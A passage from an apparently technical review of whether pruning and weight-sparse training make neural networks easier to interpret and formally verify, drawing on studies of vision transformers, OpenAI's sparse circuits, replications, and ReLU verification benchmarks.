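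Zhang tested heat maps by deleting pixels from an image in the order of their supposed importance. A map normally counts as good if the network's confidence drops quickly. The pruned transformers lost confidence faster, but they also did so when Zhang deleted pixels in random order, so the apparent improvement came from the pruned networks' fragility. The map's advantage over a random order shrank from 0.18 before pruning to 0.14 with 70% of the weights removed and 0.01 with 90% removed.

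### Is there less to trace?

The argument for removing connections applies most directly to someone who wants to follow a computation from input to output. In 2020, researchers tried this with a network that read handwritten digits. It had two hidden layers of 32 neurons each and 26,432 weights. They removed all but 539 weights, which reduced accuracy from over 95% to 90.5%, and drew every remaining multiplication, addition and nonlinearity as a graph.

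The graph still had 963 points and 1,173 lines, too many to make sense of at once, so the researchers drew each first-layer neuron's weights as a small picture and gave each digit a separate graph. Some pictures showed recognisable shapes, including one for a neuron that detected ink in the middle of the image, which was evidence against a zero. Others looked like randomly scattered pixels, and the computation after the first layer remained dense and hard to follow.

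The researchers got a clearer result by leaving the first layer unpruned and pruning the later layers harder. This network was right 93.5% of the time. It kept 95% of its weights, but its graph was much simpler because the pictures already summarised the first layer. The network gave the digit 2 a constant score, so it answered "2" only when the scores for all the other digits were low enough. It was harder than before to tell what each first-layer neuron detected, but easier to follow that neuron's output through the rest of the network. The number of remaining weights was therefore a poor guide to how readable the network was.

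The method failed on a small convolutional network. Each filter slides across the whole image, so a single first-layer weight acts at 676 positions and adds hundreds of lines to the graph. After heavy pruning, the network was only 80% accurate, and the graph for one digit still had 1,659 points.

Zhang used circuits to measure how much there is to trace in vision transformers. For each of 100 classes, Zhang looked for a circuit, a small set of activations (nodes) that could reproduce the network's decision about that class when every other node was mean-ablated. Circuits from different networks had to match their full networks equally well. Zhang also corrected for a normalisation step that amplifies the remaining signals when other nodes are ablated, which can make pruned circuits look smaller than they are.

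| | Original | 70% of weights removed | 90% of weights removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modularity of the weights | 0.27 | 0.54 | 1.03 |
| Circuit size, share of all nodes | 15.0% | 15.8% | 15.8% |
| Circuit's share of remaining weights | 22.8% | 24.2% | 24.9% |

Modularity here measures how cleanly the weights divide into groups with few connections between them, compared with shuffled weights. Pruning improved modularity considerably, but the circuits became slightly larger. They still contained about three and nine times fewer weights than the original circuits, but only because pruning had removed weights throughout the network.

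Zhang counts nodes because each one needs an explanation. Someone who traces connections would benefit from having a ninth as many in the pruned network, but would have about 11,700 nodes to explain instead of 11,100. The small increase in nodes is less certain, because pruned networks tolerate ablation poorly, which could enlarge their circuits. With a different kind of ablation, one of the networks with 90% of its weights removed no longer had clearly larger circuits than the original. But none of the alternative settings made the pruned circuits clearly smaller.

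By contrast, *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* reports circuits that were roughly 16 times smaller in language models trained with few nonzero weights from the start. Zhang suggests that training can organise a computation around scarce connections, whereas pruning removes connections from a computation that was organised without that constraint.

Pruning may still simplify the relationship between inputs and outputs. *How Does Parameter Pruning Reshape DNN Representations?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a network's output on one input as a sum of about 50 to 150 interactions. An AND interaction contributes only if every word or image patch in a set is present, while an OR interaction needs at least one of them. The paper calls interactions among up to three words or patches simple and larger ones complex.

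Researchers pruned two image-recognition networks, ResNet-56 and VGG-19, without retraining them. Accuracy stayed around 92% with up to 14.6% of parameters removed from ResNet-56 and 59.8% from VGG-19. At those levels, about 82% of simple interactions survived, weighted by strength, but only 30% of complex ones. The effects of the lost interactions almost cancelled out, leaving a net effect of about 4% of the sum of their absolute values. With 39.7% of parameters removed from ResNet-56 and 77.4% from VGG-19, most simple interactions were gone too, and accuracy was close to 10%, the level of guessing.

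Light pruning mostly removed complicated patterns that contributed little overall. But pruning can also create new interactions, which the survival rates don't include. Li and colleagues didn't test whether people found the remaining patterns easier to understand.

### Why the results disagree

The measures capture different aspects of interpretability. Network dissection tests whether a unit responds to a nameable concept, and having fewer connections to follow does not by itself improve the score. Heat maps show where in an image the evidence lies, but not what the network does with it. A traceable graph shows each step, but the values passing through it may have no clear meaning.

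Zhang's results show that these measures can be only weakly related, even within one network. Across the 100 classes, changes in circuit size were not clearly related to changes in neuron, feature or heat-map scores, and no correlation was stronger than 0.15. The studies also differed in whether and how they retrained their networks. Frankle and Bau retrained theirs almost from the beginning, Merkle and colleagues continued from the trained weights, and Li and colleagues didn't retrain at all.

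### Pruned language models

Recent work on language models mostly tests whether an explanation made before pruning still works afterwards. This work often uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to represent a model's activations as combinations of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers call these directions features and try to give each one a meaning.

Gupte, Zhang and Khalili (2026), in *When Pruning Meets Interpretability*, derive a limit on how much pruning can harm such a dictionary. If e is its original average squared error, the error after pruning a layer is at most

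(√e + (1 + L)·ε)²

where L limits how fast the autoencoder's output can change with its input, and ε² is the average squared change that pruning causes in the layer's output. This is the same change that SparseGPT tries to minimise and that magnitude pruning ignores. In tests on four models with 70 million to 9 billion parameters, magnitude pruning did the most damage to the dictionaries, and middle layers were the most sensitive. A good average can still hide failures. Gupte and colleagues note that a score of 0.99 is compatible with 5% of features behaving incorrectly.

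In *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) also trained new dictionaries on the pruned models and looked for matching features. After Wanda had removed 30% of the weights of Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, 67% of its features had a close match, although the model's perplexity had risen from 64 to 822. With 50% removed, an existing dictionary still accounted for nearly 98% of the variation in the activations, although perplexity was about 34,000. A dictionary can therefore describe a model's activations well even when the model has practically stopped working. Borobia and colleagues also found that features with close matches affected the output no more than features without them.

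The paper's most surprising result was that rare features survived pruning better than common ones. When magnitude pruning removed 30% of Gemma's weights, 76% of the rarest fifth of features survived, but only 15% of the most common fifth did. The paper suggests that common features depend on weights that many other features share.

A simpler explanation may be that rare features seem to survive because the dictionaries being compared apparently had the same random start. A rare feature gets few updates during training, so it may stay close to its starting direction in both dictionaries. Two dictionaries trained on the same unpruned model from different random starts had fewer than 4% of their features in common, far below the survival rates. Comparing dictionaries with different starts would help to separate the two explanations.

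Li and colleagues also tested four language models, removing single blocks or some of the hidden dimensions. Again, removals that did little harm mainly eliminated complex interactions, while harmful ones also eliminated many simple ones.

None of these language-model studies compared how well people could explain the behaviour of the pruned model and the original. Both dictionary studies removed individual weights, so they don't show whether deleting neurons from a language model makes the remaining neurons represent more concepts.

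## Does training with few nonzero weights produce readable circuits?

Pruning trained vision transformers didn't make their circuits smaller. Another option is to limit the number of connections during training. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes language models trained this way, with many more neurons than usual but only a few dozen connections per neuron. The accompanying paper, *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, reports that these models' circuits are much smaller and that people can follow some of them step by step. A later replication reproduced most of the size difference but raised doubts about whether the circuits show what the models actually do.

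### Training with a fixed budget of weights

The models resemble GPT-2 in design, and they learn to predict Python code. Each training step has two parts:

1. The optimiser, AdamW, updates all the weights, including those that are zero.
2. In each weight matrix, the training program keeps the weights with the largest absolute values and resets the others to zero.

Training starts with all weights nonzero. The share of nonzero weights then falls steadily over the first half of training, to about one in 1,000 in the sparsest models. Developers set the number of nonzero weights directly, so they don't need a penalty strength λ.

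A weight at zero can return only if a single update makes it larger than the smallest surviving weight, because the program otherwise resets it to zero after each step. The researchers believe their method could explore different sets of connections more efficiently.

The training program is designed to leave each neuron at least four nonzero weights, to prevent dead neurons. The researchers suspect that this keeps some unnecessary neurons alive, so even a very sparse network may contain unused components. The models also have one dense part, a table that adjusts the score of each possible next token according to the current token, so the sparse weights don't need to store common pairs of tokens. With a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens, the table has about 4.2 million entries.

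### Extracting a circuit

The OpenAI team wrote 20 tasks in which a model must choose between two ways to continue a piece of code. In one task, the model must follow a variable's name with ".add" if an earlier line made the variable a set, or with "+=" if that line made it a string. For each task, the team used a pruning algorithm to search for the smallest circuit that performs well enough.

The circuit's nodes are neurons, attention channels, and the individual places where a component reads from or writes to the residual stream. Its edges are the nonzero weights between nodes. The algorithm works as follows:

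1. It gives each node a trainable number. If the number is positive, the node works normally. Otherwise, the algorithm mean-ablates it, using its average over the training text.
2. It adjusts these numbers to lower the task loss plus a small charge for every node that stays on, while the model's weights stay fixed. For the gradients, it uses a method much like the straight-through estimator described earlier.
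3. It searches for the number of nodes at which the task loss is 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 86% for the right token. It also rescales the model's final scores, although the researchers aren't sure that this step is justified.

The researchers compared a sparse model with a dense one that predicted Python code equally well. On average across the tasks, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than the dense model's at any given task loss. The circuits were also necessary for the tasks, since ablating only their nodes severely damaged performance.

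The comparison counts edges, which gives sparse models an advantage. If ten nodes feed into ten others, a dense model has 100 edges between them, while a model with a tenth of the weights might have ten. A sparse circuit with one-sixteenth as many edges as a dense one may therefore have many more than one-sixteenth as many nodes, and researchers have to explain each node.

### How one model closes a string

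The clearest example is a circuit with 12 nodes and 9 edges. A Python string that opens with a double quote must close with one, and the same is true of single quotes. The circuit does this in two steps:

- In the first feedforward layer, one neuron responds to an opening quote of either type. Another is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one.
- Later, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening quote and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string. A positive value raises the score of a closing double quote, and a negative value raises that of a single one.

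The explanation assumes that the query, the signal that helps determine which earlier tokens the last token attends to, is constant. To check this, the researchers fixed the query at one value across all the training text. The loss rose by 0.000026 per token, compared with 0.000147 when they removed the head's output. The query is therefore nearly constant.

This description covers only what the components do in one task. The two neurons and two attention channels have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them. Only some of its nodes had the same meaning throughout the training text. The researchers are optimistic that someone could have found this circuit from the weights alone, without first choosing a task.

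The researchers chose three circuits because they looked simple and spent about a day studying each by hand. This included removing nodes that the pruning algorithm had left in even though they hardly mattered. Circuit size is therefore only a rough guide to how much work an explanation takes.

### Counting brackets, and a failure in dense models

Another circuit determines whether the model closes one list or two. An attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and this average represents how deeply the lists are nested. A later head predicts two closing brackets if the average exceeds a threshold.

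An average depends on the length of the text as well as the number of brackets. For example, suppose the signal is 1 for each opening bracket and 0 for every other token, and the threshold is 0.15.

| Text so far | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat list | 1 | 10 | 0.1 | one bracket, correct |
| Nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.2 | two brackets, correct |
| Longer nested list | 2 | 20 | 0.1 | one bracket, wrong |
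| Flat list after a comment with two stray brackets | 3 | 15 | 0.2 | two brackets, wrong |

The real model made both kinds of mistake. Stray brackets in a comment led it to close two lists when only one was open. On long nested lists, even the unpruned model closed only one list, and the error varied with the strength of the averaged signal.

Long lists also caused errors in dense models of similar ability, so knowledge of the sparse circuit had helped the researchers predict a failure in models they had not analyzed. This is stronger evidence of understanding than a small circuit alone, because the prediction could have been wrong. It doesn't prove that the dense models contain the same circuit, since any method that averages over the text would have this weakness.

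The circuit was harder to isolate than the one for quotes. Its six main channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and parts that the explanation leaves out have another 1,217. One attention layer largely repeated and amplified the work of an earlier one. When the researchers replaced its signal with a linear function of the earlier signal, the loss rose by 0.0007, compared with 0.004 when they removed the signal. They treated the later layer as redundant, deleted it and rescaled the earlier one. Tightly limiting the number of nonzero weights had therefore not removed all redundancy.

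The explanation found for the task about sets and strings is only partial. One attention head copies the variable's name to the place where the code defines its type. A later head uses the name to find that place and retrieve the type.

### What sparse training costs

If the total number of weights stays the same, setting more of them to zero makes circuits smaller but predictions worse. Widening the model without adding nonzero weights improves both. The wider model has more ways to arrange the same number of connections, and each neuron has fewer of them.

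The zeros still add to the model's description length, because a description has to specify where the nonzero weights are. Specifying 1 million positions out of 1 billion takes about 11 million bits, and the values take more. Counting only the nonzero weights can therefore underestimate the complexity of a wide sparse network.

Sparse models also take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability. Graphics processors work fastest on solid blocks of numbers. The units that multiply such blocks on an Nvidia H100 can do about 989 trillion operations per second, and the rest of the chip can do about 60 trillion. Sparse models can't use the faster units efficiently because their nonzero weights are scattered. The OpenAI team expects better software to help, but not enough for sparse models to match the efficiency of dense ones.

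The models were also small, and the researchers found it hard to keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), still lists this as a challenge. Longer training may make the problem worse, because it improved the models' predictions but generally made their circuits larger.

The researchers also tested whether they could replace each node's activation with one of just two values, so that an explanation would only need to cover when the node is on. Among models of the same total size, those with fewer nonzero weights had smaller circuits, but the replacement generally worked less well in them. The sparsest model may therefore have the fewest connections to trace but activations that are harder to explain.

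### Bridges to dense models

Because sparse models need so much compute, the OpenAI team also tried to use one to explain an existing dense model. They trained the sparse model together with bridges between the two models, placed before every attention and feedforward layer. One half of each bridge converts the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and the other half converts them back.

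Training pushes the translated activations to match the real ones. It also runs mixed models, which start as one model and switch to the other partway through, and pushes their predictions towards the dense model's. With L layers there are about 2^L ways to mix the two models, so training covers only mixtures that switch once.

The researchers then took the channel that represents quote type in a four-layer sparse model. They gave the dense model a string with an opening double quote and used a bridge to add the change that would switch the channel's signal from double to single quote. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single quote. In another task, a similar intervention made it more likely to end a line with a colon, but the effect was weaker.

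These results show that a channel in the sparse model can correspond to something the dense model uses, but not that the two models calculate it in the same way. It would help to compare the bridge with a simpler method, such as adding the average difference between the dense model's activations for the two types of quote.

### Can pruning find a circuit that wasn't there?

In February 2026, a researcher published a replication with models trained on simple stories instead of code. Its three tasks were choosing "he" or "she" to match a name, completing a version of the indirect-object task, and deciding whether a sentence should end in a question mark.

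The sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one on the two pronoun tasks. On the question task, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller. The replication measured circuit size by counting nodes, so the sparse models' advantage doesn't depend entirely on counting edges. The circuits also looked interpretable, but further tests gave several reasons to doubt that they matched the full models' computations.

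One test used a nonsense task in which the circuit had to predict "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time, while the real pronoun task needed about 10 nodes. The full model is unlikely to have learned the nonsense rule, so pruning had apparently built a new computation out of existing parts. Earlier studies had found that some subnetworks of networks with random weights did well on image tasks without the further training that lottery tickets need.

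In a large network, such a search has many small effects to choose from. Like the adversary in parameter decomposition, it can keep the effects that act in one direction and drop the ones that normally cancel them.

Other circuits solved real tasks in ways the full model didn't. In one model, an attention head normally attended from the last token to the name. After pruning, it attended equally to every token. The circuit still worked because the remaining nodes responded strongly only to names, so an average over all the tokens still carried the name's gender. An explanation based on this circuit would miss how the full model finds the name.

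Some nodes also changed roles after pruning. One responded to male names in the full model but to female names in the pruned model. Another distinguished questions from statements only in the pruned model.

The last test was whether the circuits would generalise as the full model did. In a prompt such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", the right continuation is "him", because the pronoun refers to the first name. The researcher pruned only on prompts whose two names had different genders. A circuit can also get these prompts right by choosing the pronoun that doesn't match the second name. If both names are male, this shortcut gives "her", which is wrong.

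The full model was right 89% of the time when the genders differed and 81% when they were the same, so it couldn't have relied on the shortcut alone. But 77 of 100 pruning runs with different random starts reached the target loss, and many of those 77 circuits were almost always wrong when the genders were the same. An auditor who saw only one of these circuits would expect the full model to fail on those inputs, where it is usually right. It seems equally possible for a circuit to do well on inputs where the full model fails.

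### Is sparse training at fault, or the extraction?

The critic blames the pruning algorithm, not sparse training. One weakness is that the normalisation before the final scores can amplify what pruning leaves, a problem Zhang corrected for in vision transformers. Suppose the residual stream has length 10, with a component of 1 towards the right answer. If pruning leaves a stream of length 1 with a component of 0.5 in that direction, the signal after normalisation rises from 0.1 to 0.5. Keeping the full model's normalisation factors made circuits much larger. It improved generalisation in the larger model tested but worsened it in the smaller one, so it isn't a complete solution.

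The replication also differed from the original in setting removed nodes to zero, because this usually gave smaller circuits. The OpenAI team set them to their average values. With averages, even the simple pronoun task needed about 100 nodes, and the critic later suggested that those larger circuits might have been more faithful. The specific failures in the replication are therefore not direct evidence against the circuits for quotes and brackets, which also passed manual checks.

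The OpenAI team had already acknowledged that their circuits fall short of a stricter standard, causal scrubbing. Under this standard, a circuit must keep working when the activations of supposedly irrelevant nodes are replaced with those from other random inputs. In early experiments, this was much harder to satisfy than mean ablation. The team argued that mean ablation was unlikely to make a model seem more interpretable than it is, because unrealistic activations should usually harm performance. The nonsense task weakens that argument, at least for zero ablation, since a search can select the rare combinations that help.

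Other researchers proposed leaving random or adversarially chosen parts of the network switched on, as adversarial parameter decomposition does. The critic proposed choosing a better measure of faithfulness, changing the pruning algorithm to satisfy it, and checking whether sparse models still have smaller circuits. Until someone does this, the 16-fold difference shows that a search can find smaller circuits in sparse models, but not how much simpler the models' actual computations are.

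More than one circuit may pass even a good test. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) defines non-uniqueness as two different circuits both coming within a chosen tolerance of the full model's accuracy. It measures their overlap by intersection over union, as network dissection does, but over edges instead of pixels.

The overlap between two models' circuits can also depend on which parts are compared. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained dense and weight-sparse models with about 416 million parameters to predict the next step of simple proofs in Lean, a language for proofs that computers can check. When they compared groups of connections, the circuits of a dense model and a model with 75% of its weights at zero had little in common, sometimes hardly more than chance would produce. The overlap was high when they compared the ten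 highest-scoring attention heads, but many heads had equal scores, and a fixed rule for breaking ties can pick the same heads in both models. When they broke ties at random, the overlap fell sharply.

More encouragingly, they also report that some components appeared in the circuits for proofs that combine several rules but not in the circuits for the individual rules. Ablating these components in a sparse model reduced accuracy on the combined proofs but had little effect on the simple ones. This is better evidence than showing that a circuit works in isolation, because the rest of the model stayed in place and the ablation mainly affected the combined proofs.

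*Sparse Transformer* (2026) tests circuits on 16 prompts in the style of children's stories, first by keeping only the circuit and then by removing it. On average, circuits of 20 neurons reproduced the full model's prediction almost exactly. Removing them reduced the probability of the predicted word to a median of 12% of its original value. In 5 of the 16 cases, however, more than a fifth of the probability remained, which suggests that other parts of the model supported the same prediction.

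### What do single weights do?

Another test avoids the problem of selecting a circuit. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, remove one nonzero feedforward weight at a time and record where in a text the removal changes the model's predictions most. They then ask a language model to describe what those places have in common as a short Python program, so that a computer can check whether the description applies at any other place.

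To score a description, they remove the weight everywhere and then restore it only where the description applies. The recovery is the share of the lost performance that this brings back:

recovery = 1 − (remaining rise in loss) / (rise in loss when the weight is gone everywhere)

They restore the weight only where the description applies, and then only where it does not. A weight counts as interpretable if recovery is at least 75% in the first case and at most 25% in the second, and if the description applies to no more than half of the text. The last condition excludes descriptions that apply almost everywhere.

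One weight in OpenAI's Python model matters almost only at the words "import" and "from". Removing it raised the loss by 0.00042, and restoring it only at those words reversed essentially all of that increase. In the same model, a neuron that responds to numbers has nine nonzero incoming weights, and several of them matter for numbers of a particular length.

The language model generates up to 100 descriptions for each weight. Some might fit the first text by luck, so Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim test the best one on new text. Under a stricter criterion, its average score over ten further samples must pass reliably.

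| Model | Interpretable weights, new text | Stricter test |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model, Python code | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse model, simple stories | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense model, simple stories | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense, varied text | 5.0% | 0.4% |

*The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, the ICML 2026 summary of this work, gives ranges of 17–35% for sparse models and 5–9% for dense ones. The fairest comparison is between the replication's two models trained on simple stories, because they have the same architecture and training text. The Python model's figure may be higher partly because code is predictable, since the descriptions mostly refer to particular words and their immediate neighbours.

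The percentages also depend on which language model writes the descriptions. Using a different one changed some percentages by up to about 30 points, but the ranking of the four models being compared stayed the same. The ranking is therefore more reliable than any individual percentage.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim conclude that the great majority of all parameters in the sparse models are explained, but this is mostly because zero weights count as explained. In a model with 99% of its weights at zero, 99.15% would count as explained if 15% of the nonzero weights passed the test. The 85% that failed may matter more to someone who wants to understand the model. Some of them may have a clear role that can't be described by a program that uses only nearby words.

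The test also shows when a weight matters, such as at "import", but not which predictions it raises or lowers there. Even so, the result supports sparse training without relying on the disputed pruning method. In dense models, almost no single weight had a large effect, so individual weights may be the wrong unit for explaining those models.

### Sparse connections without sparse training

If the benefit comes from having few connections to follow, it may be possible to get it without training a sparse model. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, replace a dense weight matrix W with the product of two sparse ones, A and B. They choose A and B so that, for typical inputs h, the average of

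‖hW − hAB‖²

is as small as possible for a given number of nonzero entries. This is the same kind of error that SparseGPT minimises, but here both factors are sparse and their product can still be dense.

Each column of A and the matching row of B form a unit that reads from a few inputs and writes to a few outputs. If W has 3,000 inputs and 3,000 outputs, a unit with 20 connections on each side has 40 edges to trace. An ordinary rank-one part of the matrix, such as a subcomponent from parameter decomposition, has up to 6,000.

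Yan and colleagues compared their method with others using altered models that predicted text about equally well. Their circuits generally needed fewer edges to reach the same performance on tasks such as indirect object identification, and ablating fewer edges did the same damage. In a control experiment, exact but dense factors didn't give the same advantage, so sparse connections contributed to it. Fitting the factors took less than 1% of the data that the competing methods used for training.

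The method ranks units by their estimated effect on the task and tests the ranking on new examples. This may make invented circuits less likely than they are with a search that adjusts every node to lower the task loss. But the method still sets everything outside the circuit to its average, so the objections to mean ablation also apply.

*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) fine-tunes an existing model so that each token attends to fewer others. Barez and colleagues report that the model's performance stays close to the original's and that it has fewer intermediate steps to trace. The model's other weights can remain dense.

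Ordinary models may also need less changing than the OpenAI team assumed. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) argues that dense models already have small circuits when neurons are the units. If so, the case for expensive sparse training would be weaker. But this work also judges circuits by mean ablation, so a fair comparison would have to apply the stricter tests to both kinds of model.

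None of these alternatives yet provides a full wiring diagram of a large model. The largest model Yan and colleagues tested was Qwen3.5-27B, and they replaced only one of its feedforward matrices. They replaced all 48 attention and feedforward matrices in GPT-2 small, but errors from separate layers can add up, so they had to fine-tune the nonzero values afterwards.

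## Does a sparser network make formal proofs about it easier?

Sparser networks are often much easier to verify formally, mainly because fewer of their neurons can switch on and off. A verifier takes a network, a region of inputs and a condition on the outputs, and tries to prove that the condition holds for every input in the region. The result is a proof, a counterexample (an input that breaks the condition) or no answer within the time limit. A readable circuit explains how a model handles certain inputs, but an unusual input could still produce something else. Verification is meant to rule this out. It is a stricter audit than testing, which covers only the inputs that someone tried.

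### Why the cases multiply

A ReLU network is linear as long as none of its neurons switches on or off. Within a given region of inputs, a neuron is stable if it is always on or always off, and unstable otherwise. With n unstable neurons, a verifier may have to consider up to 2ⁿ combinations of on and off, each of which gives a simple linear problem.

Suppose someone wants to prove that the six-neuron network from the first section never outputs more than 4.5 for x between 0 and 2. In this range, relu(x − 5) is always off, while relu(x) and both copies of relu(x + 1) are always on. Only the two copies of relu(1 − x) can switch, which leaves four of the 64 combinations. Merging the copies leaves two:

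- For x up to 1, the output is 1 + x, which is at most 2.
- For x above 1, the output is 2x, which is at most 4.

Unused neurons can make a proof harder even if they are stable. The quickest way to bound a network's output is interval arithmetic, which adds up the largest possible value of each term. In the cancelling pair, 3·relu(x + 1) is at most 9 and −3·relu(x + 1) is at most −3, so the pair adds 6 to the bound, although its actual sum is always zero. The bound for the whole network is 11 with the pair and 5 without it. With weights of +300 and −300, the pair would add 600 to the bound.

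A bound of 5 still doesn't prove that the output stays below 4.5. Verifiers get tighter bounds by replacing an unstable ReLU with straight lines above and below it. Between 0 and 2, relu(1 − x) never exceeds 1 − x/2, so the output is at most 1 + 1.5x, which reaches its maximum of 4 at x = 2. This proves the claim without a case split. According to the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), the best current verifiers pass such linear bounds from layer to layer and split cases only where the bounds are too loose.

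### Training a network that is easy to verify

Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018), in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, changed the training so that verification would be faster. For each image of a handwritten digit, they wanted to prove that the network would still recognise the digit if every pixel changed by up to 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1. They started with adversarial training, which trains a network on images altered to fool it, and then added four changes one after another:

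1. They added an L1 penalty on the weights, as large as possible without hurting accuracy.
2. They set weights smaller than 0.001 to zero.
3. They removed ReLUs that seemed unnecessary. If a neuron was on for fewer than 10% of the training images, they replaced it with zero. If it was off for fewer than 10%, they let its total pass through unchanged.
4. They added a penalty on unstable neurons.

The last penalty uses a lower bound l and an upper bound u on each neuron's total input:

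−tanh(1 + u·l)

If the total always lies between 1 and 3, the neuron is stable and the penalty is close to −1. If it can range from −2 to 2, the penalty is close to +1. Training therefore pushes both bounds to the same side of zero.

The verifier, from *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017), turns the network into linear constraints with one yes-or-no variable for each unstable ReLU. A commercial solver then searches for a counterexample. Each row of the table keeps the changes from the rows above.

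| Training | Test accuracy | Unstable ReLUs per image | Average solving time | Images proved robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 99.17% | 1,518 | 2,970 s | 19.0% |
| + L1 penalty | 99.00% | 505 | 22.0 s | 82.2% |
| + small weights removed | 98.99% | 503 | 11.7 s | 89.1% |
| + ReLUs removed | 98.94% | 278 | 6.4 s | 91.6% |
| + penalty on unstable ReLUs | 98.68% | 101 | 0.5 s | 94.3% |

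The L1 penalty had by far the largest effect on the share of images proved robust, and it made two-thirds of the unstable neurons stable. Removing small weights almost halved the solving time while barely changing the number of unstable neurons, so having fewer weights helps by itself.

The first row's average time isn't directly comparable with the others, because it covers only 100 images with a limit of one hour each, while the others cover 10,000 images with a limit of two minutes each. The times also exclude setting up the constraints. With setup included, the last change reduced the time per image from 16.0 to 5.5 seconds, a factor of 3 instead of 13.

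All five networks withstood a strong attack on about 95% of the images, so the changes made robustness easier to prove but hardly increased it. For the last network, the verifier left only about 5 of the 10,000 images undecided.

Penalizing unstable neurons reduced accuracy more on the CIFAR-10 photographs. When each pixel could change by up to 8/255, the penalty nearly tripled the share of images proved robust, from 7.1% to 20.3%. But ordinary accuracy fell from 50.7% to 40.5%, and accuracy under attack fell from 31.3% to 26.8%. Xiao and colleagues suggest that a robust classifier for these photographs may need more unstable neurons.

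### Removing neurons or removing weights

If unstable neurons are the main obstacle, removing neurons should help more than removing the same share of weights. Guidotti, Leofante and colleagues (2020), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, tested both approaches on small digit-reading networks. They removed neurons with a version of network slimming, described earlier, and weights with magnitude pruning. They then ran three verifiers with a limit of ten minutes per problem. The table gives the results for the smaller network.

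| | Original | 90% of weights removed | About 75% of neurons removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden neurons | 112 | 112 | 27 |
| Weights | 52,896 | 5,290 | 9,624 |
| Accuracy | 98.2% | 98.2% | 95.1% |
| Solved by Marabou, out of 19 | 0 | 8 | 18 |
| Solved by MIPVerify, out of 20 | 0 | 5 | 16 |
| Solved by ERAN, out of 20 | 0 | 14 | 20 |

The network with fewer neurons was easier to verify even though it had nearly twice as many weights as the other pruned network. But when ERAN only calculated bounds without splitting cases, it took 0.40 seconds per image for the network with fewer neurons and 0.23 seconds for the one with fewer weights. Which kind of pruning helps more therefore depends on how the verifier works.

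Removing neurons also lowered accuracy by three points and reduced the network's score against a simple attack from 0.32 to 0.17. The attack scores did not drop like this on a second dataset, which contained clothing photographs. Very sparse weights caused numerical errors in two of the verifiers, so some problems went unsolved because the software failed.

Removing neurons helps a verifier that splits cases, but it may make the remaining neurons harder to label, as discussed earlier. This tradeoff complicates the choice of complexity penalty.

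### Recent methods and larger networks

Newer penalties target the bounds directly. Tsay (2026), in *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models*, penalised either the number of unstable neurons or the gap between each neuron's bounds. The solver then had to find a network's lowest output, which also proves that the output never falls below that value. For networks with five layers of 25 neurons trained without these penalties, solving took longer than the 30-minute limit. The new penalties shortened solving times by a factor of up to 10,000.

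At the lightest setting, the penalty on widths reduced the five-layer networks' average test error by 22%, while L1 multiplied it by 33 and L2 by 12. However, Tsay didn't divide the L1 and L2 penalties by the number of weights, so the same λ may have made them much stronger than the penalty on widths. The comparison doesn't show that a carefully tuned L1 penalty would do so badly.

Pruning after training can produce gains of similar size. *Pruning for efficient deterministic global optimization over trained ReLU neural networks* (2026) reports speedups of one to four orders of magnitude. Pruning removed yes-or-no variables and tightened the bounds. The tightening compounded from layer to layer, so deep and narrow networks gained most. A verifier can also simplify its own copy of the problem. In *Fast SDP certification of neural networks*, Boyer et al. (2026) removed neurons that are always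 on, which cut one method's computing time by more than half but somewhat weakened the bounds.

Verifiers now work on much larger networks than these. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes benchmarks that include an image-recognition network with 138 million parameters. But the network's size is a poor guide to how hard a problem is. Some problems allow only a single pixel to change, which leaves most neurons little room to switch on or off, while others allow all 150,528 input values to change. The competition's vision transformers have only two or three layers and classify about 60% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images correctly, and their problems allow changes of at most 1/255 per pixel. Their designers made them shallow and narrow because transformers are difficult to verify.

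### Shorter proofs from better explanations

Most verifiers use little knowledge of what a network has learned. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) investigated whether an explanation of the network could shorten a proof. They trained 151 small transformers, each with one attention head and no feedforward layer, to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The models give each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next smaller one, then copy the number that gets the most.

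The researchers wanted to prove a lower bound on each model's accuracy over all 16.8 million possible inputs. Running the model on every input gives its exact accuracy but takes an enormous amount of computation. The other proofs in the table use progressively more of the explanation.

| Proof | Approximate operations | Average accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
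| Check simplified inputs | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use the whole explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |

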